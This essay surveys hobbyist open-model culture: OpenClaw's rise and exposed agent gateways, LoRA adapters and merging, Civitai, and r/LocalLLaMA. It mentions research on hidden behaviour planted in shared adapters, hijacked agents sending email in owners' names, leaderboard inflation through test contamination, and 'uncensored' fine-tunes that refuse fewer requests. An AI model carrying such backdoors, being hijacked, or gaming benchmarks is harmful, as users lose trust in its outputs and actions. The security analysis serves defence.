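Businesses have more to do than hobbyists, because a product has to work for many customers at once and keep working after the next update. Mozilla and SlashData's May 2026 survey covered 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI features to their applications. They complained about cost more often than about performance. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

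The 12-point gap compares rates among each kind of model's users, and open models have more users. Multiplying each rate by the share of developers who used that kind of model shows that about 40% of all the developers surveyed had an open model in production and about 45% had a closed one. Half of the developers used both kinds, so many of them could try an open model cheaply and keep a closed one for the finished product. Some of the gap may come from people experimenting more with models that are free to download.

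Still, the developers did complain about the work around the model. Security or compliance concerns (26%), maintenance and updates (24%) and the difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling (23%) ranked behind cost but ahead of poor performance. A company that sells access to a closed model does most of this work itself and includes it in the price, so it is selling packaging along with the model.

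Mozilla concludes that the obstacle to using open models is tooling, not budget. In its survey, production rates for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while rates for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. If money or expertise were the problem, large companies should put open models into production more often too. This is suggestive, but large companies also have reasons to prefer closed models that are largely unrelated to tooling, such as contracts that already cover security and medical privacy rules. Stronger evidence comes from developers who had given up on open models. They mentioned cost about as often as those who had stayed, but mentioned operational difficulties more often. Mozilla has an interest in this conclusion because it has been calling for investment in this kind of tooling, and the survey shows what developers complained about,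 which may not be what would change their decisions.

### OpenClaw

One programmer built OpenClaw by packaging models that companies had already trained, and most of its users reached those models through hosted services. OpenClaw is an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The user sends it a message through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw passes the message to a language model, along with notes from earlier conversations and a list of available actions. The model chooses an action, such as searching the inbox, and OpenClaw performs it on the user's computer and sends back the result. This repeats until the task is done. The model can be Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek or a model on the user's own machine.

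The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It got its present name on 30 January 2026, after Anthropic complained that an earlier one, Clawdbot, was too close to Claude. Few people noticed it for two months. Then Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that it had gained more than 85,000 GitHub stars, which are one-click public bookmarks, in about a week. The count reached 247,000 on 2 March, and in May *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) put it above 360,000, the sixth highest of any project on the site. Growth then nearly stopped, and the count had passed 370,000 by August.

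GitHub stars measure attention, and the number of users is much less certain. In July 2026 OpenClaw announced that people were creating 4.5 million new agents, which it calls "claws", every week. That rate would produce more than 58 million in three months, which is hard to reconcile with the levelling-off on GitHub. One person can create many agents and abandon them, so the figure is probably many times the number of regular users. In March Krebs on Security (2026) described such agents as growing in popularity with developers and IT workers, a much smaller group than the project's announcements suggest.

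OpenClaw's packaging simplified daily use much more than installation, which was easy only at the start. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a post on uzyn.com, praises the guided setup that follows a single command but says that the real work, which amounts to running a server, begins afterwards. In daily use, people message OpenClaw as they would a friend, in an app already on their phones, and do not have to keep adjusting it. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, one enthusiast's account on Hugging Face, contrasts this with the programming agent Claude Code, whose expert users constantly refine their instructions. When the enthusiast told OpenClaw once that it was going round in circles, it wrote itself a note and mostly stopped.

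Several other explanations fit the same facts. The software had been available since November, but the surge came only after a post on the technology site Hacker News in late January, which *Agents Unleashed* mentions. In the same days an entrepreneur launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and journalists wrote about both. The project changed its name twice within a week, which gave them another story. All Things Open credits developers' distrust of services that take control of their data, and the "skills", or reusable sets of instructions, that users could share with one another. It also repeats a story about an agent that negotiated thousands of dollars off a car by email while its owner slept. The models had to be good enough for such stories to happen. The two-month delay suggests that the packaging was not sufficient by itself, although Steinberger kept improving the program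 during that time.

Surveys of users do not settle how much packaging adds. In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw. Those who found it intelligent, personal and better than the alternatives liked it more, and those who liked it more intended to keep using it. Du did not ask how easy it was to use. Everyone in the sample had already got it running, and 59% had a postgraduate degree, so the survey provides little evidence about people who couldn't set it up.

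There is better evidence of what the packaging left undone. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between January and April 2026. They used a language model to select first-hand accounts and label what mattered to each writer and whether the writer got it, which gave 73,093 usable posts. People's needs were met 68% of the time when they wrote about whether the agent did the task, but 35% of the time when they wrote about the money, time or effort it used. Cost, what the agent could access and how to install it were among the topics that drew the most concern relative to how often people raised them, while the underlying model was not.

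People are more likely to post when something breaks, and the human checks covered only 400 posts, which the researchers had also used to write their definitions. Even so, the difference between the two figures is too large to dismiss. OpenClaw removed a lot of work from the task itself but gave users new work, such as watching the bill and deciding what the agent could access.

Businesses soon tried to take over that work. In February the owner of AI.com ran a Super Bowl ad for a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skills. Willison (2026) found that visitors could only reserve a name, and he thought the product looked like vaporware. Nvidia later released a version that installs together with its own open models in one command, and Microsoft built one for offices. Von Hippel's account of user innovation predicts something like this, because companies can spread the cost of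 support over many customers.

Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the original project. Osawa and Drew write in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* that volunteers who could hardly keep up continued to run it for a time. By July the foundation, whose main donors include OpenAI, had hired full-time staff. On 30 August it released OpenClaw 2.0, with changes from 933 people, 569 of them first-time contributors. The installer now looks for what the computer already has, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and local models. OpenClaw says it moved most other settings out of the initial setup, so that people can finish configuring the agent by talking to it.

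Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, dates the peak of public interest in OpenClaw to March, five months before its easiest version came out. In TechSpot's view, most people had by then moved to agents inside apps they already paid for, which do perhaps 80% of the same work. If that is right, OpenClaw lost users to better packaging, since someone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription could get most of the benefit without installing anything.

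### The price of easy defaults

Most users never learn about the choices built into a tool. For a long time, Ollama let a model read only 2,048 tokens at once by default and dropped the excess without an obvious warning, so someone who pasted in a long report could get a fluent summary of only part of it. In January 2025, many people typed Ollama's command for "deepseek-r1" and thought they were running the famous model on a laptop. The real R1 has 671 billion parameters, but the default download was a far smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Some of those people judged R1 by the smaller model.

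Defaults that affect security can do more damage. A local model server normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so Ollama does not ask for a password. An owner who wants to reach the model from a phone, or who moves it to a rented machine in a data centre, may change one setting so that the server accepts requests from other computers. Unless a firewall or something similar blocks access, anyone on the internet who finds the address can then run prompts at the owner's expense or delete the models. An open ComfyUI server can be worse, because its add-ons are ordinary programs, and someone who manages to install one can run whatever they like on the machine.

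OpenClaw shows how often this happens once a tool becomes popular. Its gateway, which connects the agent to the user's apps and files, was meant to accept connections only from the same computer. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a classification of agents, cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet. Attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them through publicly known flaws. The paper gives three causes: mistakes in setting up Docker (a system for running programs in isolated packages), installation on cloud servers, and owners who opened the gateway deliberately. A stranger who gets into a model server can waste its owner's electricity, but one who takes over an agent may be able to read the owner's email and send more in their name.

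Easy installation made this worse by changing who ran a server. *Who is OpenClaw for?* argues that people with enough skill to follow the steps often lack the skill to understand what access they have granted. One of the project's maintainers warned in January that the software was too dangerous for people who could not use a command line. Documentation is unlikely to help much. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, acknowledged that OpenClaw's developers had written security pages but thought that most average users would not fully understand the problems. He also thought that no patch can remove the tension between usefulness and safety, since giving an agent more access makes it both more useful and more dangerous.

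He is right about access, but many of the risks come from choices that developers could have made differently with little inconvenience to users. The Stable Diffusion web interface blocks the installation of add-ons once the owner lets other computers connect. Owners can lift the block, but they have to type an option with the word "insecure" in its name. OpenClaw 2.0 went partway in this direction. It hides passwords from the model, makes some approvals expire, and can run the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed space that limits the damage a mistaken or hijacked agent can do. But TechSpot notes that the sandbox is off by default, so the people who accept the default settings, who probably need it most, go without it.

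## Shared fine-tunes, adapters and merged models

Installers and interfaces don't change a model's weights, so everyone who downloads the same file gets the same model. A model that draws in one illustrator's style, or stays in character through a long story, needs different weights. Until late 2022, changing the weights took more memory than most hobbyists' computers had.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With Adam, the usual training method, the computer stores four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient (the correction computed from the latest batch of examples) and two running averages of past corrections. At 16 bits per number, the 7B LLaMA takes 14 GB to run but about 56 GB to train, plus memory for intermediate results.

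Stable Diffusion has only about a billion parameters, so a powerful gaming graphics card could train it. In August 2022, Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator a new subject from a few photographs, and hobbyists soon applied it to Stable Diffusion. Each run took about twenty minutes and produced a complete new model of several gigabytes, according to *Introducing LoRA*, a post by the model-hosting company Replicate. Someone who wanted twenty styles therefore had to store twenty almost identical models.

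### How an adapter works

An adapter stores only the change to a model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for Low-Rank Adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft for language models. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and trains a separate change to it:

*W′ = W + BA*

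If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is a small number called the rank. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W, so the runtime can add the two.

A rank-1 change to a 3 × 3 matrix shows how this works. Let B be the column (2, 0, 1) and A the row (0.1, −0.2, 0). Each row of the product BA is A multiplied by one number from B, so the rows are (0.2, −0.4, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0.1, −0.2, 0). Six trained numbers determine the changes to nine weights, but every row has to be a multiple of the same row, so the nine changes can't vary independently. A higher rank loosens this restriction.

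Adapters save more on larger matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of a rank-r adapter as r × (inputs + outputs) numbers for each matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. In the 7B LLaMA, adapting two such matrices in each of the 32 layers takes about 8.4 million numbers, which fit in a 17 MB file. Training still needs the 14 GB of frozen weights in memory, but the four numbers stored for each adapter parameter add less than 0.1 GB. In 2023 other researchers showed that the frozen weights could be quantized to four bits during training, which cuts the 14 GB to about 3.5 GB.

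Training starts with B full of zeros, so at first the adapter changes nothing. Hu and colleagues expected a small adapter to be enough because they thought that adapting a trained model to a new task requires only a simple change. They tested the idea on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

| Model | Numbers trained, full fine-tuning | Average score | Numbers trained, LoRA | Average score |
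|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 86.4 | 0.3 million | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 355 million | 88.9 | 0.8 million | 89.0 |
| DeBERTa XXL | 1,500 million | 91.1 | 4.7 million | 91.3 |

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" takes its scores for full fine-tuning from earlier publications, so LoRA's slight lead means little, but LoRA clearly kept up. The tasks are fairly narrow, so the results are weaker evidence of how well LoRA can teach a model a great deal of new material. Raising the rank would help with that, since LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as the rank grows, but it would also make the file larger.

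Makers of image adapters mostly use low ranks. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a paper on finding adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hub. Rank 16 was the most common, at 47%, and about a quarter had rank 8 or lower.

### From a language-model paper to image generators

Microsoft's researchers designed LoRA with large companies' problems in mind. With GPT-3, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, still far more than any home computer has. Storing 100 adapted versions of the model would take about 354 GB instead of 35 TB, which matters to a company with many customers.

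Simo Ryu, a developer who posts as cloneofsimo, saw that hobbyists with image generators had the same storage problem on a smaller scale. The update notes on his project page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *lora*, begin on 10 December 2022, about a year and a half after the LoRA paper but less than four months after the release of Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)* credits Ryu as the first to try the method on Stable Diffusion.

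Ryu used existing mathematics and an existing image model, and wrote on the project page, "I'm just applying them here". The result was still a large practical improvement. The files took up 1 to 6 MB, and Replicate, which worked with Ryu to offer the method as a service, said training could take as little as eight minutes. Five to ten pictures were enough for an object, though a style often needed 20 or more. Replicate had an interest in promoting the method, but it also reported that LoRA did worse than DreamBooth on faces, which did not quite look like the person.

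The method reached users through tools that other people built. A converter that produced files for AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, based on another programmer's script, already appears in the first dated note. By 29 January 2023, Hugging Face had added LoRA to Diffusers, its software library for image generators. Twenty people contributed code to Ryu's project, but Ryu made 115 of its 151 recorded changes. Others gave advice, such as which settings worked and how long to train.

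### Stacking and weighting

An adapter is a separate change, so users can turn it up or down. The runtime multiplies the change by a weight, α, before adding it:

*W′ = W + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂*

When the weight α is 0, the adapter does nothing, and at 1 it has the same effect as in training. Ryu advised lowering α when an adapter was too strong and raising it slightly above 1 when it was too weak. A negative weight reverses the change. Some popular adapters, called sliders, rely on this. One makes people in a picture older at positive weights and younger at negative ones.

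Because adapters' changes to a model's weights add together, a user can combine a character from one maker with a drawing style from another, although nobody trained the two together. But both adapters often change the same weights. Suppose an original weight is 0.31, a style adapter raises it by 0.04 and a character adapter lowers it by 0.04. With both at full strength, the weight stays at 0.31 and neither adapter has any effect there. If both change a weight in the same direction, they can push it further than either maker intended and spoil the picture. Users therefore adjust the strength of each adapter until the result looks right, often setting both below 1, which is full strength.

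Ryu's first tool for joining two adapters into one file introduced another source of interference. It added the thin matrices before multiplying them, which kept the file small. But (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) equals B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ plus two extra terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which nobody had trained. Multiplying first and then adding B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ avoids the extra terms, but saving the exact combination takes a larger file.

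### What Civitai added to the files

A folder of 5 MB adapter files is hard to use because it's difficult to tell from a file's name what pictures it will produce. Civitai, which started in 2022, gave each file a page with sample pictures, tags, download counts and ratings. Visitors could often see the text prompt and adapters used to make a sample picture, then copy them. ComfyUI's saved diagrams similarly let people copy whole sequences of operations.

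Civitai had three million registered members and 10 million monthly visitors in November 2023, with about 7,000 people joining each day, according to *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the $5.1 million investment. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) gives the same membership figure for November 2024. That date is probably a year late, since 7,000 people a day would have added about 2.5 million more members by then.

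The site also gave people reasons to make adapters. Its virtual currency, Buzz, cost a dollar per thousand. Users spent it on generating pictures on Civitai's computers, tipping creators and offering bounties, the site's name for paid requests. Ghosh and colleagues counted 4,847 bounties, of which 2,984 were for LoRAs, and the average payment was only five or six dollars. Users could buy Buzz by card until May 2025, when the site lost its payment processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

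Ratings and previews help people find adapters that make attractive pictures, but they don't show what else a file does. *Customization under Fire* (2026), which studies how an attacker could plant hidden behaviour in adapters, points out that users have no practical way to inspect a file before they use it. The most popular adapters have been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times, so one bad file could reach a lot of people.

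When the same site hosted models and ran them, users also no longer needed their own graphics card. They could choose an adapter from its preview and use it in the browser without downloading it or knowing what a LoRA is.

### Merging models

Merging combines the weights of two or more complete models. In the simplest version, each new weight is a weighted average of the two old ones:

*W = (1 − λ)W₁ + λW₂*

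If a weight is 0.30 in the first model and 0.50 in the second, and λ is 0.25, the merged weight is 0.35. The program does two multiplications and an addition for each weight. For two 7B models, it repeats this seven billion times, which an ordinary processor can finish in minutes. Most of that time is spent reading and writing the files. Training, by contrast, repeats the model's full arithmetic on thousands or millions of examples.

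Averaging two models makes sense only if the same position in both files does a similar job. Two networks trained separately can learn the same skill with their internal parts in a different order, and averaging them would then mix unrelated numbers. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), develops a way to line up such networks first. Hobbyists mostly avoid the problem by merging fine-tunes of the same base model, since fine-tuning changes the weights only a little and keeps the parts in the same order.

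Merging two fine-tunes of the same base model is closely related to stacking adapters. If W is the base model's weights and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes each fine-tune made to them, an equal merge is ½(W + Δ₁) + ½(W + Δ₂) = W + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂. The result is the base model with each change at half strength, which helps explain why a merge can write a bit like both its parents without being as good as either at its speciality. Crisostomi found that these changes tend to have low rank, the property that LoRA relies on.

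Users of Stable Diffusion were merging complete models before Ryu's project existed. Averaging leaves no record of where a weight came from, so the only evidence of which models went into a merge is usually what its maker writes down. OrangeMix is a family of anime image generators that one person merged and published on Hugging Face. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, quote its maker warning that many of the ingredients came from a leaked commercial model. Users kept asking whether they could sell the pictures and found different answers on different sites.

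Many language-model hobbyists began merging models in 2023, when a free program called mergekit let them do it by writing a short settings file. Around the start of 2024, merged 7B models filled many of the top places on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their scores on automatic tests. Hugging Face eventually added an option to hide merged models. Forum users complained that some of these models were no better to talk to than the models they were made from.

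Luck and selection would inflate the leaderboard scores of merged models even if nobody cheated. Suppose someone makes 50 merges that would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, scores typically vary by about 1.4 points through chance, and the best of 50 independent scores would be about 3 points too high on average. Merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller. But leaderboard positions often depended on fractions of a point, and makers could keep merging the top scorers. Some models had also been trained on test questions, and a merge can inherit this advantage from a parent.

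It is unclear how many merges gained in this way, since much of the criticism rests on users' impressions. The criticism applies more to how people chose the models than to merging itself. Averaging takes almost no computation, but finding good proportions means testing many candidates, which requires a graphics card. Crisostomi's thesis includes a method that cuts the computation needed for such testing by up to 50 times. A careful maker would use one set of questions to find the proportions and report the score on another. Companies now publish merges too, such as VIDRAFT's Darwin models, which reached most of their users through volunteers' conversions.

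### What people make fine-tunes for

The best figures on shared models are for image generation. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Wagner and Cetinic collected records of 232,164 files published on Civitai between November 2022 and January 2025. Adapters made up 94% of the files and complete models only 4%. Half of the files had the tag "character" and 32% had the tag "anime". About 15% of the adapters depicted identifiable real people, and Civitai banned such adapters in May 2025.

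Tags are an imperfect guide to an adapter's purpose, because makers choose them partly to attract attention. Wagner and Cetinic found tags such as "female" even on adapters that only changed the drawing style. People mostly publish adapters for characters and styles, but the thirty most downloaded tend to fix something the base model does badly or add something its developer left out. Ten of them are "negative embeddings", tiny files that steer the model away from common faults such as malformed hands. Several others add detail or adjust the lighting, and at least six are plainly for sexual images.

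The training tools may also have pushed makers towards anime. Each training picture needs a caption, and most makers use a program to write it. Wagner and Cetinic looked for signs of these programs in the 40,000 most downloaded files and could identify the captioning system for about 11,000. More than 70% of the captions matched programs trained on the tags of Danbooru, an anime picture site with many sexual tags, and 14% matched a general-purpose captioner. Popular training software includes the Danbooru-based programs, so a person training an adapter on photographs may get captions that use anime fans' vocabulary.

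Role-play is one of the best-known purposes of hobbyist language models. Hobbyists train them on fiction and invented conversations so that the models keep up a character's voice and, often, refuse fewer requests. Hugging Face has a tag for such models, and Choksi and colleagues found enough discussion around it to track. Their count measures comments, though, not how many people use role-play models or for how long.

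Language and specialist knowledge are smaller but steadier reasons to fine-tune a model. In the Hugging Face complaint threads that Liu and colleagues sorted, the most commonly requested extra function was support for a particular language, such as Japanese or French, though it came up in only seven of 662 threads. Training and fine-tuning came up 67 times. The threads mostly concerned smaller models, and people found the work difficult even with LoRA, whose smaller files do not shorten the time needed to prepare good examples. In science, a few specialised models attract more substantial help. Outsiders contribute a lot of code to Geneformer, a model trained to find patterns in gene activity, whereas on most models' pages they mainly correct the documentation.

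### Why most are soon abandoned

Choksi and colleagues examined all of the roughly 1.12 million public models that appeared on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% ever received a comment or a proposed change. Among those that did, activity lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Bigger communities declined more steeply, whereas popular open-source software projects tend to last.

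The figures include official releases as well as fine-tunes, and they measure discussion. Someone may use a working model for years without posting about it, and much of the talk about a quantized copy happens on the converter's page. The 43-day figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long people use a model, but a fair sign of how long its maker can expect help or feedback.

Fine-tunes are short-lived mainly because they can't easily move to a new base model. An adapter is a set of changes to particular matrices, and a new generation of models usually has matrices with different sizes or contents. When a better base appears, the maker has to train again. In the 2026 survey, 69% of image adapters were for FLUX, a model family that first appeared in August 2024, and only 4% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had dominated a few years earlier. The survey covered a single hub, and adapters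 for older models may be more common elsewhere.

Fine-tunes are easy to abandon because they are easy to retrain. Most of the effort goes into collecting the pictures or conversations used for training, and the maker still has those. Programmers who switch software may have to rewrite much of their own work, so they have reason to keep maintaining the old software, but someone using a language model can often replace it by choosing another file from a menu.

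People also stop using many adapters because they have served their purpose. *Customization under Fire* reports, from a case study by Runpod, a company that rents out graphics cards, that Civitai's users trained 868,069 LoRAs a month on the site. That is nearly four times the number of files published there in its first two years or so. Runpod has a commercial interest in the figure, which may also cover an unusually busy period, but even a much lower one would mean that people never published most of the LoRAs they trained. Someone who wants twenty pictures of their dog as an astronaut can make them in an evening and never use the LoRA again.

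People keep using old base models, however. Most of the thirty most downloaded adapters on Civitai in January 2025 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Total downloads favour older files, but people were also still making new adapters for the model. LibLib, a Chinese hub, received 261 of them in one month in the summer of 2025, almost three years after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out. The model runs on modest graphics cards, and the thousands of adapters that already exist for it are another reason to keep using it.

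Choksi and colleagues ranked OrangeMix among the ten models with the most sustained discussion, alongside releases from OpenAI and Meta. Its users kept exchanging prompts and ideas, and they were unusual in staying with one model. By contrast, users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, gathered around each new release, asked how to get it working and left for the next one within weeks. Choksi and colleagues suggest that this turnover is why lasting communities form on Discord and Reddit, where the conversation can continue after everyone has changed models.

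## How forums organise the work and set norms

r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum about running models at home, is one of the busiest places where hobbyists keep talking as new models replace old ones. Lee and colleagues collected its posts and comments from 10 March 2023, the day Gerganov published llama.cpp, to 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. After removing bots, deleted items and one-word replies, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments.

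That is too much to read closely, so the researchers used a program to sort the posts into 56 topics and sampled mainly from the most discussed threads in 23 of them. One researcher then labelled the comments by hand and discussed the labels with the others. They report the sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place, and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. The smaller comment figure may cover only labelled comments, but that would not explain the ten-post difference. A bigger problem is that a sample of popular threads leaves out those nobody answered, so the study is better evidence of how members help one another than of how often they do.

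### From an unfinished post to a shared tool

Much of the work on the forum follows a cycle. Someone posts something useful but incomplete, other members point out what is missing, and somebody adds it, often a person who didn't work on the original.

In the WizardVicunaLM project, for example, a member fine-tuned a language model on a new mixture of training conversations and posted the result, but lacked the computing power to train larger versions and offered no quantized copies. Commenters asked for other sizes almost at once. Several members then lent their own machines, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and uploaded them in various quantized formats.

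Sometimes the gap is a fault in a widely used tool. When updates to llama.cpp kept breaking people's model files, many members backed the new GGUF format as the permanent fix. One experienced member instead made a fork, a separately developed copy of the code, and turned it into KoboldCpp, which aimed to be more stable. In another case, members were showing off programs that search a collection of documents and pass the relevant passages to a model (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), but few could say how accurate their programs were. Commenters discussed shared tests, and one contributor went on to build AutoRAG, a toolkit that sets up such programs and helps evaluate them in a standard way.

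Lee and colleagues labelled comments on development threads, and their results suggest that few people do this kind of work. They labelled 100 comments as requests for more details and 101 as accounts of personal experience, but only five as offers of computing power or money. At least half of the 5,647 people in the sample commented just once. One llama.cpp developer complained that the project was "chronically understaffed". This is compatible with von Hippel's account, which requires only that some users innovate and share, but it means that a popular tool can depend on a few volunteers.

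### Why members run models at home

Members gave control as one of their main reasons for running models on their own computers. One had built routines around ChatGPT that unannounced updates kept breaking, whereas a model file on a person's own disk stays the same. Others cared about privacy, including a member who used a language model in therapy and could not send patients' words to an outside company.

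Members disagreed about whether running models at home saves money. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another calculated that an Apple laptop running a small model nonstop would take six years to pay for itself, compared with paying OpenAI. Both can be right, because the first figure leaves out the price of the computer. Running models at home is cheap for people who already own the hardware and use it heavily.

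Many members also disliked refusals. They called the safety filters of commercial models paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to a dull knife. They used "uncensored" fine-tunes, which refuse fewer requests, for purposes from horror stories to erotic role-play. But in the threads that Lee and colleagues labelled, fewer comments mentioned censorship (34) or role-play (42) than privacy (129), cost (144) or the pleasure of building and experimenting (284). These counts depend on the choice of threads, so they are only a rough guide to what matters most to members.

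The most common practical complaint was about setup. One member asked why running a language model should be harder than running Firefox, and gave up after finding that Ollama had no Windows version. Ollama has since released one, so the complaint is partly out of date. Members also said open models lagged behind commercial ones in general ability and in languages other than English.

### Credit, released code and public tests

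Forums have few formal powers over people who build things, but members have expectations of one another, and some of these probably help tools to spread. Members thank and name contributors, which gives volunteers some return for unpaid work. They also press people to release their code. The developer of PocketPal, an app for running models on a phone, first showed it without the code, then published the code after an enthusiastic response, so anyone could add to it instead of starting again.

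Members also test claims in public. When someone posts impressive scores, experienced users ask whether the poster chose the tasks that made the model look best, and the poster usually runs more tests or improves the model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he trusted only two evaluations of language models, and one was this forum's comments section. Public testing may also speed up development, because a stranger could report in an hour a fault that might take one developer weeks to find. This is an inference, as Lee and colleagues did not measure how long any of this took.

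The same habits protected members from harm. Members warned one another about malicious GGUF files, and a commenter told one developer that a program should collect user data only with consent. Members showed much less interest in harm they might do to others.

### Refusing to help

Members of r/LocalLLaMA mostly opposed restrictions on open models. They argued that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available, and that banning models from trusted sites would push people towards anonymous downloads, which are more likely to contain malicious code. Lee and colleagues describe the members as seeing little risk in misuse, but their table lists 14 comments under high perceived risk and 14 under low. The example they print for high risk concerns companies that sell artificial companions, so the worried members may not have been worried about misuse.

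A restriction can be worth having even if it stops only some people. The members are right that restrictions do not stop everyone, as the LLaMA leak showed, and skilled, determined people will find a copy somewhere. But many honest beginners fail at the installation steps, so some malicious ones should too. The members' argument is weakest for people who would try something harmful only if it took five minutes.

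David Gray Widder and colleagues studied the same problem from the developers' side in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), interviewing contributors to an open-source deepfake project. Deepfake software puts one person's face or voice into a recording of another, and the contributors knew that people could abuse it. An open-source licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, so they could not forbid a use and still call the project open source. They could still decide what people might discuss in the project's own spaces and whom to help, which can matter a great deal when beginners find the software hard to use.

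*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes a limit to such rules in its summary of the interviews. If a project is too strict, people can copy the code and continue elsewhere, where the original contributors have no influence. Contributors who care about misuse may therefore do more good with moderate rules that keep people in the project.

This danger is greater when the person who copies the code can also maintain it. Anyone can copy code in seconds, but the copy soon stops running if nobody who understands it keeps it up to date. KoboldCpp lasted because a capable person wanted to maintain it. Refusing to help should therefore slow a misuse that interests only beginners, but do little against one that attracts a skilled developer or makes enough money to hire one. Sites that host code can also remove it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces*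 (2023) notes that GitHub left faceswap, a well-known deepfake project, online for years but quickly took down some other models after users reported them.

### Licence terms that disappear along the way

Developers of open-weight models often set their own rules in a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of models had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and that another 3.4%, Google's Gemma models and their relatives, came under a separate use policy. Gemma's terms, for example, forbid making pornography and require anyone who shares the model or a modified version to include a copy of the agreement.

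People often drop these terms. Someone who fine-tunes Gemma and uploads the new model to Hugging Face has to label it with a licence, and may pick a permissive one, which allows almost any use. Anyone who then merges that model with another sees only the new label. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found 162 kinds of licence and a general drift from commercial terms towards permissive ones, even where this probably broke the original agreement. Some of the drift is probably due to carelessness, since model descriptions got shorter over successive generations and the phrase "automatically generated" became much more common in them.

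Licence terms are also lost when developers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developer dropped restrictive clauses and published under permissive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed 232,270 chains of datasets, models and applications. In 39% of them, a component with no known licence led to a product with a definite one. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training datasets, so even a careful developer often cannot check the licences of the data.

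Someone who fine-tunes Gemma and gives it a new licence label cannot grant permissions that Google withheld, so a company that relies on the label takes on a legal risk without knowing it. In practice, few people obey terms they have never seen. Losing the original terms probably matters most to businesses, which tend to check licences before they build on something. Most hobbyists were never much constrained by the terms. Members of r/LocalLLaMA pointed out that the commercial limits in such licences were far above anything they expected to earn. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone who wants to make forbidden pictures.

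Some licence conflicts would be easy to fix. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype program that encodes almost 200 clauses from standard and model-specific licences as rules, and it can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. *Don't Trust the Label* advises rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or gated access, where people must apply before downloading. But volunteers' converted copies make gated access easy to get round.

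### Longer texts from rescaled positions

Hobbyists have also changed how laboratories build models. LLaMA was limited to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which frustrated people who wanted to continue a long story. In June 2023, while training a role-play adapter called SuperHOT, a hobbyist who posts as kaiokendev found a way to extend the limit to 8,192 tokens with a tiny change to the code.

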